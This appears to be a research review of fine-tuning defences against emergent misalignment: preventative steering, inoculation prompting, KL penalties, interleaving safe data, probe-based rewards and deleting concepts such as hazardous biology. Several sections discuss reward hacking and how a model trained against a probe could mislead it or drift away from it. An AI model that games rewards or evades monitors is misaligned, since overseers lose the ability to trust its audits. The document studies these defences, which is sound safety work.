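Developers may also want to steer as a precaution when the data contain nothing harmful. One small trial tested this by training a model on correct medical advice while adding the "evil" vector, at a strength that had completely prevented evil when the advice was wrong. The steered model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 after ordinary training and 72.4 before training. With or without steering, training cut the rate of mistaken medical answers from 12 to 4 per cent, so the steered model's retained gain was 100 per cent.

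This result is encouraging, and it is better evidence than the MMLU score alone because it measures something the model learned. However, the model doesn't need the "evil" direction to give correct medical advice. A dataset where the model needs the steered direction for a useful purpose would be a harder test.

Precautionary steering can also push a trait below its original level. If training on the data would not otherwise change a trait, adding its vector gives the later layers too much of it, so training lowers the model's own component. In the experiments on clean medical data, steering reduced flattery and hallucination from somewhat higher levels to almost zero. This effect is a problem when a developer wants to keep a trait at its original level. When Grant and colleagues steered against optimism, training on optimistic answers lowered the model's optimism score from 77.7 to 67.5.

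A model's willingness to refuse harmful requests can also change greatly while its MMLU score stays stable. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* measured this with HarmBench, a collection of such requests. After training on invented answers, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 91.2 per cent of the requests. Steering against hallucination at strength 3 cut this to 6.3 per cent, although the hallucination score was still 70. The other two models showed the same pattern. Steering was therefore much better at preventing harmful compliance, a side effect of the training data, than at preventing hallucination, the trait it targeted.

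The unintended effect was welcome here, but it is more evidence that the vector affects behaviour its label doesn't cover. Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, while compliance on another test of unsafe requests fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so changes this small may be noise, but the 85-point drop on Qwen2.5-14B is too large to dismiss as noise.

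### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting supplies the unwanted trait in words, for instance by adding an instruction to show malice and cause suffering before each evil training example. *Inoculation prompting* (2025) explains that because the prompt already makes the model behave badly, training puts less pressure on it to internalise the behaviour. The paper treats preventative steering as a version of the same idea that uses a vector instead of a prompt.

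*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes the effect slightly differently, as recasting a bad action as benign. A model that writes insecure code without being asked is harming the user, but a model that writes it when asked to for a lesson on security is following instructions. The original work on emergent misalignment found that adding such requests to the training data prevented the misalignment.

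The measurements by Grant and colleagues fit this account better for inoculation prompts than for preventative steering. Inoculation prompts lowered the average loss on evil answers from 3.703 to 3.358, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.831. The evil prompts also reduced the gradient's cosine with the "evil" vector almost to zero (0.0023) but did not reverse its sign. So inoculation removes most of the push towards evil along this direction, while preventative steering replaces it with a push away.

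That difference matters most when the model already has the trait. In the model that scored 91.7 for evil, adding three inoculation prompts lowered the score by only 0.7 points compared with continued training alone, whereas preventative steering lowered it by 61.0. A single fixed prompt worked better than a varied set. In a milder case, six such prompts lowered the score from 34.3 to about 25.5 on average, but preventative steering lowered it to 2.1.

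Using one fixed prompt also made prevention far more effective. On flattering data, ordinary training gave a flattery score of 94.1. Sampling from three prompts lowered this to 41.1, and using a single prompt lowered it to 5.6 on average. But the single "evil" prompt also prevented nearly all learning of capital letters, as the table shows, and a prompt about capital letters, with no mention of evil, cut the evil score to 18 per cent of its usual level.

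One reason may be that the model learns to connect everything in the data with the prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and nielsrolf, 2026) contrasts this possibility with the usual explanation. If this is right, the model may have learned the capitals but produce them only in a context like the one it saw during training. It would have failed to generalise the habit rather than to learn it, although a user who wanted the habit would see the same result.

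Grant and colleagues found some evidence of such a connection for both methods. They trained models with one system prompt (a general instruction at the start of a conversation) and tested them with another. Changing the prompt lowered the evil score from 33.3 to 4.8 in models trained with preventative steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 in those trained with inoculation prompting, but by only 6.7 points in models trained ordinarily. Much of the evil behaviour that remained after either method therefore depended on the training context. However, using a random fact as a prompt gave almost no protection, so a consistent cue is not enough to produce the effect.

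Seemingly minor training choices also affect how selective inoculation is. Grant and colleagues trained a model on answers in capitalised Spanish, with a prompt that mentioned only Spanish. The prompt prevented the model from learning Spanish, but under their usual settings the model also learned only 35 per cent as much capitalisation as it would have without the prompt. Calculating the loss on the answers alone, rather than on the questions and instructions as well, raised this to 92 per cent, and using settings from earlier work raised it to 98 per cent. Even with those earlier settings, the figure was only 58 per cent when the model had written the Spanish answers itself.

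Longer training can recover some of the lost learning. With three "evil" prompts, the model had learned only 9 per cent of the usual capitalisation after one pass through the data but 51 per cent after three, so the prompts had partly delayed the harmless habit rather than blocking it. However, the extra passes also raised the model's evil score from 9 to 35 per cent of the undefended level. Anthropic reports that training for more epochs sometimes weakens inoculation. It adds that how strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour only roughly predicts how well it will protect against that behaviour, so developers may struggle to choose good prompts in advance.

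### Which method interferes less?

In 2026, researchers in the SPAR fellowship compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting in five fine-tuning settings. In one, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user proposed the right answer and the model agreed. This training risked teaching the model to agree with wrong answers too. Preventative steering reduced this sycophancy more than inoculation prompting did, without making the model worse at mathematics.

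In another setting, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model learned from mathematics problems in Spanish and French. Adding a Spanish vector during training suppressed Spanish more than the best inoculation prompt, and French became the main language of the answers. A combined vector, Spanish minus French, could suppress one language almost completely while the model learned the other. Prompts gave less control. Instructions such as "don't speak French" failed to encourage French, whereas subtracting the Spanish vector encouraged it strongly.

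The remaining comparisons are less informative. The researchers reported that both methods completely prevented emergent misalignment after training on obvious lies and on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). A reader objected that, without any defence, only 2.6 and 1.4 per cent of answers in those settings were misaligned, and that the test used just eight questions. Sampling more answers per question makes the score on those eight more precise, but does not show whether the result holds for other questions. The reader also pointed out that, in the original work on emergent misalignment, the rate of misaligned answers was about two-thirds lower on a new set of questions.

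This is a strong objection to the claim that the two methods prevent misalignment equally well. It does not affect the flattery and language results, which used different tests. Those results favour steering, but they partly conflict with the results from Llama and Qwen3-4B, where inoculation prevented far more evil, so no single ranking of the two methods fits both sets of experiments.

The quality of the vector may explain part of the conflict. In the SPAR flattery test, steering beat inoculation when the researchers computed the vector from examples similar to the training data, and lost when the examples were less similar. Grant and colleagues had a more extreme problem with Qwen3-4B, which refused to give evil answers. Their usual procedure therefore produced a direction that distinguished refusals from normal replies, and steering with it did not protect the model. They had to compute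 the direction from evil text written by another model.

Inoculation prompting is easier to use than preventative steering because it needs no vector. It also leaves the model's activations alone, so interpretability tools can still provide a more independent check on the trained model. Preventative steering seems the better choice when the model already has the trait or developers need to combine several directions. For supervised fine-tuning on clearly described bad behaviour, inoculation is probably worth trying first, with a check on what else it suppresses. The SPAR researchers note that the comparison may come out differently for frontier models. They also did not test reinforcement learning, where preventative steering has stopped one model from making any progress.

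### Is this removal or association editing?

Preventative steering does not remove the concept during training, because adding the same vector to all activations preserves the differences between them.

The drop of 7.0 units after training does not show that the concept has gone either. The concept is hidden from a linear classifier only if evil and ordinary text have the same average activation, whatever that average is. In a made-up example, the average along the "evil" direction might fall from −23 to −30 for evil text and from −33 to −40 for ordinary text. The gap between them would still be 10, and a classifier could tell them apart as easily as before.

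Association editing is a closer comparison, because after training with preventative steering, the same evil texts evoke a weaker response along the "evil" direction. But developers who edit an association choose which link to change, such as the one from gender to a hiring score. With preventative steering, they choose a direction and a strength, and training determines which weights change and which inputs those changes affect. Preventative steering is probably best described as lowering the model's default level of a trait while leaving the concept available.

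If this is right, a steered model could still recognise malice and write a convincing villain when asked. There is little evidence on the second point. After training on obvious lies, the steered model in the SPAR comparison gave fewer misaligned answers than the inoculated model when a system prompt told them to be evil. Steering may have weakened the model's ability to play the part. Alternatively, the inoculated model may have learned to connect bad behaviour with such prompts, or the two models may have differed in how well they followed instructions. Nadaf's test of how well a model portrays a competent villain would help settle the question, especially alongside a classifier trained to detect malice from the steered model's activations.

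## Learning unfamiliar tasks under intervention, with and without reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far trained models on data that teach an unwanted trait. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't tell in advance which uploads are harmful, so it may want to apply the same defence to all of them. That defence could make it harder for a model to learn a harmless task, such as answering questions in Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues tried to measure this effect by applying several defences while training models on both harmful and harmless data.

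### The defences and the tasks

Two of their defences supply the unwanted trait during training: preventative steering with an "evil" vector, and inoculation prompting with a system prompt telling the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant. The other three work differently:

- A KL penalty discourages any change in the model's predictions. The loss becomes $L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}$, where the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the trained and original models give every possible next token the same probability, and grows as they diverge.
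- LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations, at every fifth layer.
- Interleaving mixes ordinary helpful answers into the training data. In the main runs, these extra answers amounted to 5 per cent of the dataset.

Kaczér and colleagues ran most of the tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a rank-32 LoRA, a steering strength of 5 and $\lambda = 0.1$. Four of the datasets contain harmful answers: code with hidden vulnerabilities, and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. The harmless tasks are arithmetic with swapped operators, questions about Faroese texts, and school mathematics.

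The arithmetic task tests whether a model can learn something that contradicts what it learned before. For example, $(4+2)\times(4\div2)-2$ normally equals 10. If plus and times swap meanings, $4+2$ becomes 8, $4\div2$ is still 2, $8\times2$ becomes 10, and the answer is 8. A harder version also swaps minus and divide, and the hardest rotates the meanings of all four symbols.

Faroese has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in the data used to train assistants. The model reads a passage and has to give an answer that exactly matches the reference answer.

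### Swapped operators and Faroese

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Training | Plus and times swapped | Both pairs swapped | All four rotated | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.00 | 34.30 | 37.68 | 41.60 |
| Preventative steering | 34.88 | 31.80 | 39.23 | 48.80 |
| Inoculation prompting | 34.60 | 33.90 | 38.40 | 43.00 |
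| KL penalty | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 44.55 |
| LDIFS | 29.40 | 34.90 | 37.69 | 39.45 |
| Interleaving | 28.52 | 35.10 | 38.17 | 40.90 |

Preventative steering retained 116, 92 and 104 per cent of the gain on the three arithmetic tasks and 117 per cent on Faroese. The arithmetic figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. For instance, two versions of interleaving that differed only in their safe examples scored 28.52 and 36.72 on the easiest swap. A large reduction in learning would still have been visible, but none appeared.

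The improvement in Faroese is probably real. Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment with five runs per setting, and the average score rose with steering strength, from 40.7 without steering to 45.1 at strength 2 and 48.9 at strength 5. They suggest that the vector may prevent overfitting, but they don't know why it helps. Training with a random vector of the same length would show whether the effect is specific to the evil vector. The untrained model got nothing exactly right, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected form of an answer rather than Faroese itself.

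The KL penalty completely prevented the model from learning the swapped operators, because it penalises every departure from the original model's predictions and this task requires them. On algebra with the usual symbols, where the original model was already competent, the penalised model scored highest, at 48.20 per cent, compared with 37.00 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It also learned Faroese well, perhaps because the answers appear in the passage and so don't conflict much with what the original model would predict.

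Still, a penalty with a weight of 0.1 should not have blocked the lesson entirely. Suppose the original model is almost certain of the usual answer, and the data call for another one. If the trained model gives the new answer a probability of $p$ and the usual one $1-p$, the task loss is $-\log p$ and the penalty is about $-\lambda\log(1-p)$. Their sum is lowest at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 91 per cent when $\lambda = 0.1$. Penalties can also measure the divergence in the other direction, which gives a similar result if the original model gave the new answer a one-in-a-thousand chance. The penalty may therefore have been stronger in practice than its weight suggests, for example if the code added it up over tokens but averaged the task loss. Or the model may have needed more training to get started.

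The result for swapped operators shows that one setting of a KL penalty can stop a model learning an unusual task, but a weaker penalty might have let the model learn it and still been useful. On the insecure code, a weight of 0.03 reduced broad misalignment from 4.01 to 0.54 per cent while the model retained 97 per cent of what it learned from the narrow task. At 0.1, it retained only 47 per cent.

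### Harmful advice and insecure code

Steering interfered with learning much more when the training data was harmful. Kaczér and colleagues measured broad misalignment with general questions, and what the model had learned from each dataset with 30 unseen questions on that dataset's subject. A judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

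| Data | Broad misalignment, ordinary → steered | Narrow lesson, untrained | Narrow lesson, ordinary | Narrow lesson, steered | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% → 0.08% | 2.96% | 51.60% | 51.28% | 99% |
| Medical | 19.75% → 0.17% | 0.23% | 51.73% | 29.67% | 57% |
| Security | 26.25% → 1.75% | 1.90% | 16.83% | 6.17% | 29% |
| Legal | 25.29% → 1.00% | 0.00% | 22.73% | 3.93% | 17% |

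A model that gives bad legal advice is not useful, but the results show how well a defence can separate two lessons in the same data. The separation was almost perfect for code and poor for legal advice. Training on secure code also raised the narrow code score, to 14.64 per cent, so the score must reflect something besides deliberate vulnerabilities. The retained gain is still 99 per cent when measured from that baseline.

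The results probably differ because the model learns both bad advice and general cruelty from the advice datasets through the same feature. Harmful legal advice is itself a mild form of the malice that the "evil" vector represents, so when steering lowers the model's malice, the bad advice disappears along with the cruelty. Writing insecure code doesn't require malice, as Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tuning runs showed.

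Part of the loss may be an artefact of measurement, because the same alignment score measures both lessons, as in Nadaf's experiments. A test of the model's legal knowledge or style might show that it had learned more than the table suggests.

What a model learns from harmless data has little in common with the steered trait, which explains why it still learned swapped operators and Faroese under steering. These results also count against the idea that the model learns the habits that steering suppresses but shows them only when the vector is present. Kaczér and colleagues added the vector throughout training on Faroese and left it out of the test, and the model answered better than usual, so a model can carry a skill over from steered training to ordinary use. But a feature shared by the habit and the steered trait can't fully explain the suppression, because steering also suppressed the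 harmless capital letters in Grant and colleagues' evil answers. It may matter that those answers taught the model to be evil and to use capital letters at the same time.

The cost also depends on the strength. The next table gives the rate of broad misalignment followed by the rate for the narrow lesson.

| Steering strength | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% / 51.73% | 25.29% / 22.73% |
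| 1 | 2.50% / 52.57% | 9.46% / 13.67% |
| 2 | 2.46% / 48.83% | 3.38% / 8.93% |
| 3 | 0.54% / 41.87% | 1.50% / 6.23% |
| 5 | 0.17% / 29.67% | 1.00% / 3.93% |

On the medical data, steering at strength 1 removed 87 per cent of the broad misalignment without impairing learning of the narrow task. Almost all the narrow learning lost at strength 5 was lost in removing the last 2 points of misalignment. On the legal data, misalignment and narrow learning fell together from the lowest strength. Weak steering therefore sometimes offers a much better trade-off, but on code it made many answers incoherent. At strength 1, 55 per cent of the code model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 19 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 3 per cent at strength 5. Kaczér and colleagues chose the highest strength partly for this reason.

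A larger model did not learn the narrow tasks better under steering. In Qwen2.5-32B, also at strength 5, the rate of bad medical advice fell from 64.33 per cent with ordinary training to 3.20 with steering, and the rate of bad legal advice fell from 31.33 to 0.87. Even the rate of insecure code fell, from 56.67 to 46.27. Strength 5 may steer the larger model more strongly, so these results don't show that steering impairs learning more as models grow. But developers can't assume that a strength tuned on a small model will suit a large one.

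### Mixing in safe answers

Changing the data was the defence that interfered least with learning. Interleaving random safe answers with the training data reduced broad misalignment to between 0.58 and 4.42 per cent across the four harmful datasets, and the model still learned the narrow tasks almost as well. But its general answers were often incoherent, and adding more safe data generally made this worse.

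Kaczér and colleagues improved the method by choosing safe answers that misaligned models find much harder to predict than an aligned model does. They gave each question-and-answer pair $d$ the score

$$s_d = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models and $\varepsilon$ keeps very small losses from dominating the ranking. If an aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test, so the method did not need to know the harmful data in advance. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the final version also drops answers that begin with phrases such as "sorry" or "cannot".

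With 5 per cent of these selected answers, broad misalignment fell by an average of 94.3 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent for steering. The models kept 96 to 109 per cent of their gain on the narrow lessons. Steering's one clear advantage was coherence. Only 2 to 6 per cent of the steered models' general answers were incoherent, compared with 11 to 15 per cent for the models trained with selected answers.

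The 32-billion-parameter model needed more safe data. After training on bad medical advice with 5 per cent as many selected safe answers added, 7.89 per cent of its general answers were misaligned, compared with 0.38 per cent under steering. Raising the share to 50 per cent reduced misalignment to 0.42 per cent, and the model still learned most of the narrow task (60.30 per cent compared with 64.33). This requires 50 per cent more data, but the result suggests that much of what steering suppresses need not be suppressed to prevent broad misalignment.

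LDIFS shows that preserving a model's ability to learn is not enough to make an intervention useful. The models learned every task about as well as usual, but they also became about as misaligned as usual.

### School mathematics by reinforcement learning

Steering did the most damage in reinforcement learning, even though the data had nothing to do with evil. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, using an algorithm called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes four answers and a judge gives each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the other three:

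$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An answer could earn up to 9.5 points: 5 for following a required layout, 3 for being correct and 1.5 for containing a well-formed number.

| Training | Accuracy | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 100% |
| Preventative steering, strength 1 | 66.0% | −1% |
| Preventative steering, strength 5 | 38.3% | −115% |
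| Inoculation prompting | 91.0% | 101% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 87.7% | 88% |
| KL penalty, weight 1.0 | 61.3% | −20% |
| Interleaving, 20% random safe answers | 93.7% | 112% |

At strength 5, steering lowered the model's accuracy by more than ordinary training would have raised it. Each figure is an average over three runs. According to the results tables, the test had 100 problems, although the appendix also mentions the full test set of 1,319. The steered runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, but the gaps of 25 and 52 points from ordinary training are too large to be noise. The evidence still comes from one small model learning one task.

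A plausible explanation is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own steered attempts. Supervised data contain the right answer whatever the vector does to the activations, but in reinforcement learning the model has to find that answer while the vector interferes. If all four attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward for correctness, so the update can teach the model about layout but not about mathematics.

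The chance that a group of four contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1 - q^4 - (1-q)^4$$

where $q$ is the chance that any one attempt is right. At $q = 0.66$, close to the untrained model's accuracy, about 80 per cent of groups contain both. At $q = 0.02$, only 8 per cent do, and at $q = 0$ none do.

The training records fit this hypothesis but don't test it. Accuracy during training was 92.9 per cent in the ordinary runs, 0.0 per cent with steering at strength 1 and 10.7 per cent at strength 5. The stronger vector allowed more correct answers during training yet produced the worse model, so a shortage of good attempts can't be the only cause. A direct test would let the model write its attempts without the vector and add the vector only when calculating the update. If the model then learned normally, the steered attempts would be the problem.

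Kaczér and colleagues tested the version of the model from each run that had earned the highest reward during training. In a run where the reward collapses, that may be an early version that has hardly changed. The score of 66.0 might therefore come from something close to the original model, in which case the fully trained model could be worse.

Inoculation prompting also instructs the model to be malicious during training, but the model learned mathematics just as well with it. The harm from steering therefore seems to come from how it changes the activations. For now, inoculation or interleaving looks much safer than steering in reinforcement learning.

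### Rewards from a model's own activations

Another way to use interpretability in reinforcement learning is to calculate the reward from the model's activations without changing them. This is useful when checking answers takes a lot of work. For instance, it may take many web searches to establish whether a biography contains invented facts, but a probe can often detect from the activations that a claim is doubtful.

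Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this approach to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, first had a much larger model with web search label claims as true or invented, and label attempted corrections as good or bad. They trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. Reinforcement learning then went as follows:

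1. Gemma answers a question that calls for many facts.
2. One probe finds the claims in the answer, and another estimates whether each is invented.
3. When a claim looks invented, Gemma has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it, and then writes the retraction or correction.
4. A further probe scores the result. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance, which the original Gemma provides.

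The scoring probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the trained model's text. A change in the trained model's activations therefore cannot increase its reward unless the text changes too. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the work, presents this as a way to avoid fighting gradient descent, since the gradient never passes through the probe.

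The main result is a 58 per cent reduction in hallucination, of which Prasad and colleagues attribute only 10 points to the trained model hallucinating less in the first place. They attribute another 13 points to its corrections and retractions. The other 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The full figure also relies on generating 32 candidate corrections and using the probes to choose one. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model hallucinated roughly 31 per cent less without any reinforcement learning.

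Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that the search-based grader would have cost about $344,000. The grader's expense also makes it hard to tell how much less the model learned with probes. Calculating what fraction of the gain was retained would require a matching run with the search-based grader as the reward, to compare with the 10-point improvement.

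The evidence on existing abilities is fairly reassuring. Scores on most of the ten benchmarks changed by less than a point, and the largest change was on MMLU, which fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Goodfire describes this as no degradation, which is slightly generous. Some of the tests also seem to have measured the model's ability poorly, since the original Gemma scored 23.3 on a mathematics benchmark where its published score is 83.8. A loss of skill could be hard to detect when the starting score is so low.

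The trained model made fewer errors while making about as many checkable claims per answer as before training (63.4, compared with 63.6). A judge model preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9 per cent of the time. These checks are useful because a model can easily avoid inventing facts by being cautious. They don't show whether the trained model would learn a new subject as readily as before.

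### Does training on a probe spoil it as a check?

Many safety researchers object to this approach because they want to use interpretability to audit finished models. If developers reward a model for satisfying a probe, it may learn to do so without losing the bad behaviour. The model would then look better to auditors, who could no longer trust the probe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique" and argues that developers should train only on a model's final output.

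Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts this argument for straightforward training of language models. He thinks a system with separate parts for beliefs and desires might avoid the most obvious failure. The probe would read the beliefs and the reward would change only the desires, so training would have no direct way to alter the representations that the probe reads. Byrnes later added that the system could still come across a deception the probe misses, and the reward would then make it more common.

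Similarly, the frozen copy removes the incentive to change internal representations, but the model can still earn a high reward with text that misleads the frozen probe. Prasad and colleagues found that this did not spoil their results, but say it might with more training. The probes also chose corrections about as well using the trained model's activations as using the original's, although this comparison comes from a single run.

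Goodfire's conclusion that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations seems too strong, because the reward never depended on the trained model's representations and so did not favour changing them. The result is good evidence that a probe can keep working after training if it reads a frozen copy of the model, but little evidence about what happens when it reads the model being trained. Early evidence on that case is less encouraging. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that simple probe penalties left a model slightly worse at its task than before training, and that its representations drifted away from the probe even though no gradient passed through it.

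Probes can also become unreliable when nobody trains against them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe before reinforcement learning to detect whether the answer to a question could be derived, then applied it unchanged afterwards. In ten runs that ended in collapse, the probe still generally scored derivable questions higher than underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its average score for underivable questions had risen above zero, the cutoff for labelling a question derivable. Auditors using that cutoff would have misclassified many of those questions, though they could correct this with a few labelled examples from the trained model.

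Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and auditing. Training tools run at every step, so they must take little compute, as probes do. A finished model needs only one thorough audit, which can use slower and more flexible methods. A model that had learned to satisfy the probes might still fail the audit. But Goodfire acknowledges that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training that makes one unreliable could make others unreliable too.

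## Deleting a concept and relearning it later

Steering and probe-based rewards leave a concept inside the model. When the knowledge is dangerous, such as how to make a virus more infectious, developers may want to delete it so thoroughly that fine-tuning can't restore it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anybody can download and train.

When developers delete dangerous knowledge from a model, they want it to be hard to relearn. That difficulty would be a problem if they had deleted too much, or if a hospital later wanted to teach the model ordinary virology. In both cases, it is useful to compare the edited model with one that never learned the topic. If the edited model learns the topic faster, some of the knowledge was probably still there. If it learns more slowly, the deletion has damaged its ability to learn the topic.

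### Reserving a place for a concept

Deleting a concept is easier when developers know where it is. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose the place before training begins. They tested the idea on a toy network that compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers, then reconstructs the colour from them. The network scales each compressed vector $\hat z$ to length 1. For examples labelled "red", training adds the penalty

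$$1 - \hat z \cdot \hat v_{\text{red}}$$

which is smallest when $\hat z$ points along $\hat v_{\text{red}}$, here the first axis. Another term keeps the vectors for different colours from crowding together. About 83 labels, some of them deliberately unreliable, were enough for a training run of 96,064 samples.

Red can be suppressed or deleted once its location is known. Suppression subtracts the red component from the compressed vector each time the network runs, so red returns when suppression is switched off. Deletion permanently sets to zero the weights that write to or read from the first axis. The table shows how much each intervention added to the reconstruction error.

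| Colour | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: deletion | Isolated: suppression | Isolated: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, a network that output middle grey for every red input would have an error of 0.25, and one that output a random colour would have an average error of 0.33. Both interventions therefore removed nearly all of the network's ability to reproduce red.

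In the anchored version, deletion also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, an essay about the work, explains that nothing had stopped the network from using the first axis for other colours. Suppression spared cyan, apparently because it acted only on vectors pointing towards red, whereas deleting the axis removed both ends of it. The isolated version fixes this by penalising every colour for using the first axis early in training, then giving the axis to red. Clean deletion thus took more preparation than clean suppression. It was also less reliable, as its selectivity varied much more between training runs. The table shows the most selective models from 60 runs of each version.

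Fraser and Wielopolski did not test relearning in their main experiments, and they warn that deletion may leave traces that help an attacker recover the concept. A short calculation suggests what further training would do. Let $a$ be a weight that writes to the deleted axis and $b$ a weight that reads from it, so that an input $x$ contributes $abx$ to the output. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the output, then

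$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = b\,x\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = a\,x\,g$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both zero, their gradients are also zero, so ordinary training on colours never restores the axis. But the network could relearn red on its four other axes, so deleting the axis may not permanently delete the concept.

### Sending a topic's updates to removable parameters

Anchoring shapes the activations directly. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, instead controls which parameters each training example can change. For a layer's output $h$ and a mask $m$ of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

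$$h' = m \odot h + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(h)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and "stop" leaves a value as it is but blocks the gradient from flowing back through it. The whole layer therefore contributes to the prediction, but the example trains only the parts where the mask is 1.

Cloud and colleagues delete a topic by adding new neurons to a model, training it from scratch while routing the topic's updates to those neurons, and then removing the neurons. A few steps of fine-tuning on other text repair the damage from the removal. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the data.

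Leaving forest stories out of the training data was the method most resistant to retraining when every forest story had a label. When some labels were missing, routing did better, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to "absorption", in which the model also uses the new neurons on unlabelled forest stories once those neurons represent forests, and so learns less about forests elsewhere in the network. Routing also worsened performance on the remaining stories, in proportion to how much data was routed.

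They also routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", in a model of 0.7 billion parameters. Removing the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. After 32 steps of repair on web pages and a short retraining on two biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on web pages. Most of the initial damage was therefore general and easy to repair, while some of the damage to biology lasted. However, retraining on only two texts is a very weak attempt to restore the deleted knowledge.

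Selective Gradient Masking is a stricter version, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It sets aside a small group of parameters, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, for the unwanted topic and leaves the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$, for everything else. Training then depends on the label of each text:

- On text labelled as the unwanted topic, the whole model makes the prediction, but the update changes only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$.
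- On text that is confidently labelled as something else, the method sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero before the prediction, so the rest of the model learns to manage without it.
- On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual and can change everything.

At the end of training, developers permanently set $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero. This method differs from the earlier one mainly in that it masks the parameter gradients after they are computed, instead of blocking gradients at the activations. Blocking them at the activations also distorts the signal that reaches earlier layers, which Shilov and colleagues think is why the original method did more harm to other knowledge.

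One experiment tested how much knowledge of a topic leaks into parameters that aren't deleted, by training a model on stories in English and Spanish and then deleting Spanish. In one run, the model read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7 per cent as many. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

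### What deleting biology cost

The main experiment removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, and biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer, the removable parameters were one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons.

Shilov and colleagues compared this with two ways of filtering the data. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they fitted a curve $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$ relating an ordinary model's loss $\ell$ to its training compute $C$. They used it to work out how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach each method's final loss. The table shows how far this falls short of the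 full training compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

After masking and deletion, the model predicted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment about as well as an ordinary model trained with 62 per cent of the compute. The models trained on filtered data have negative figures for general knowledge because the compute saved on biology went towards training them on other articles.

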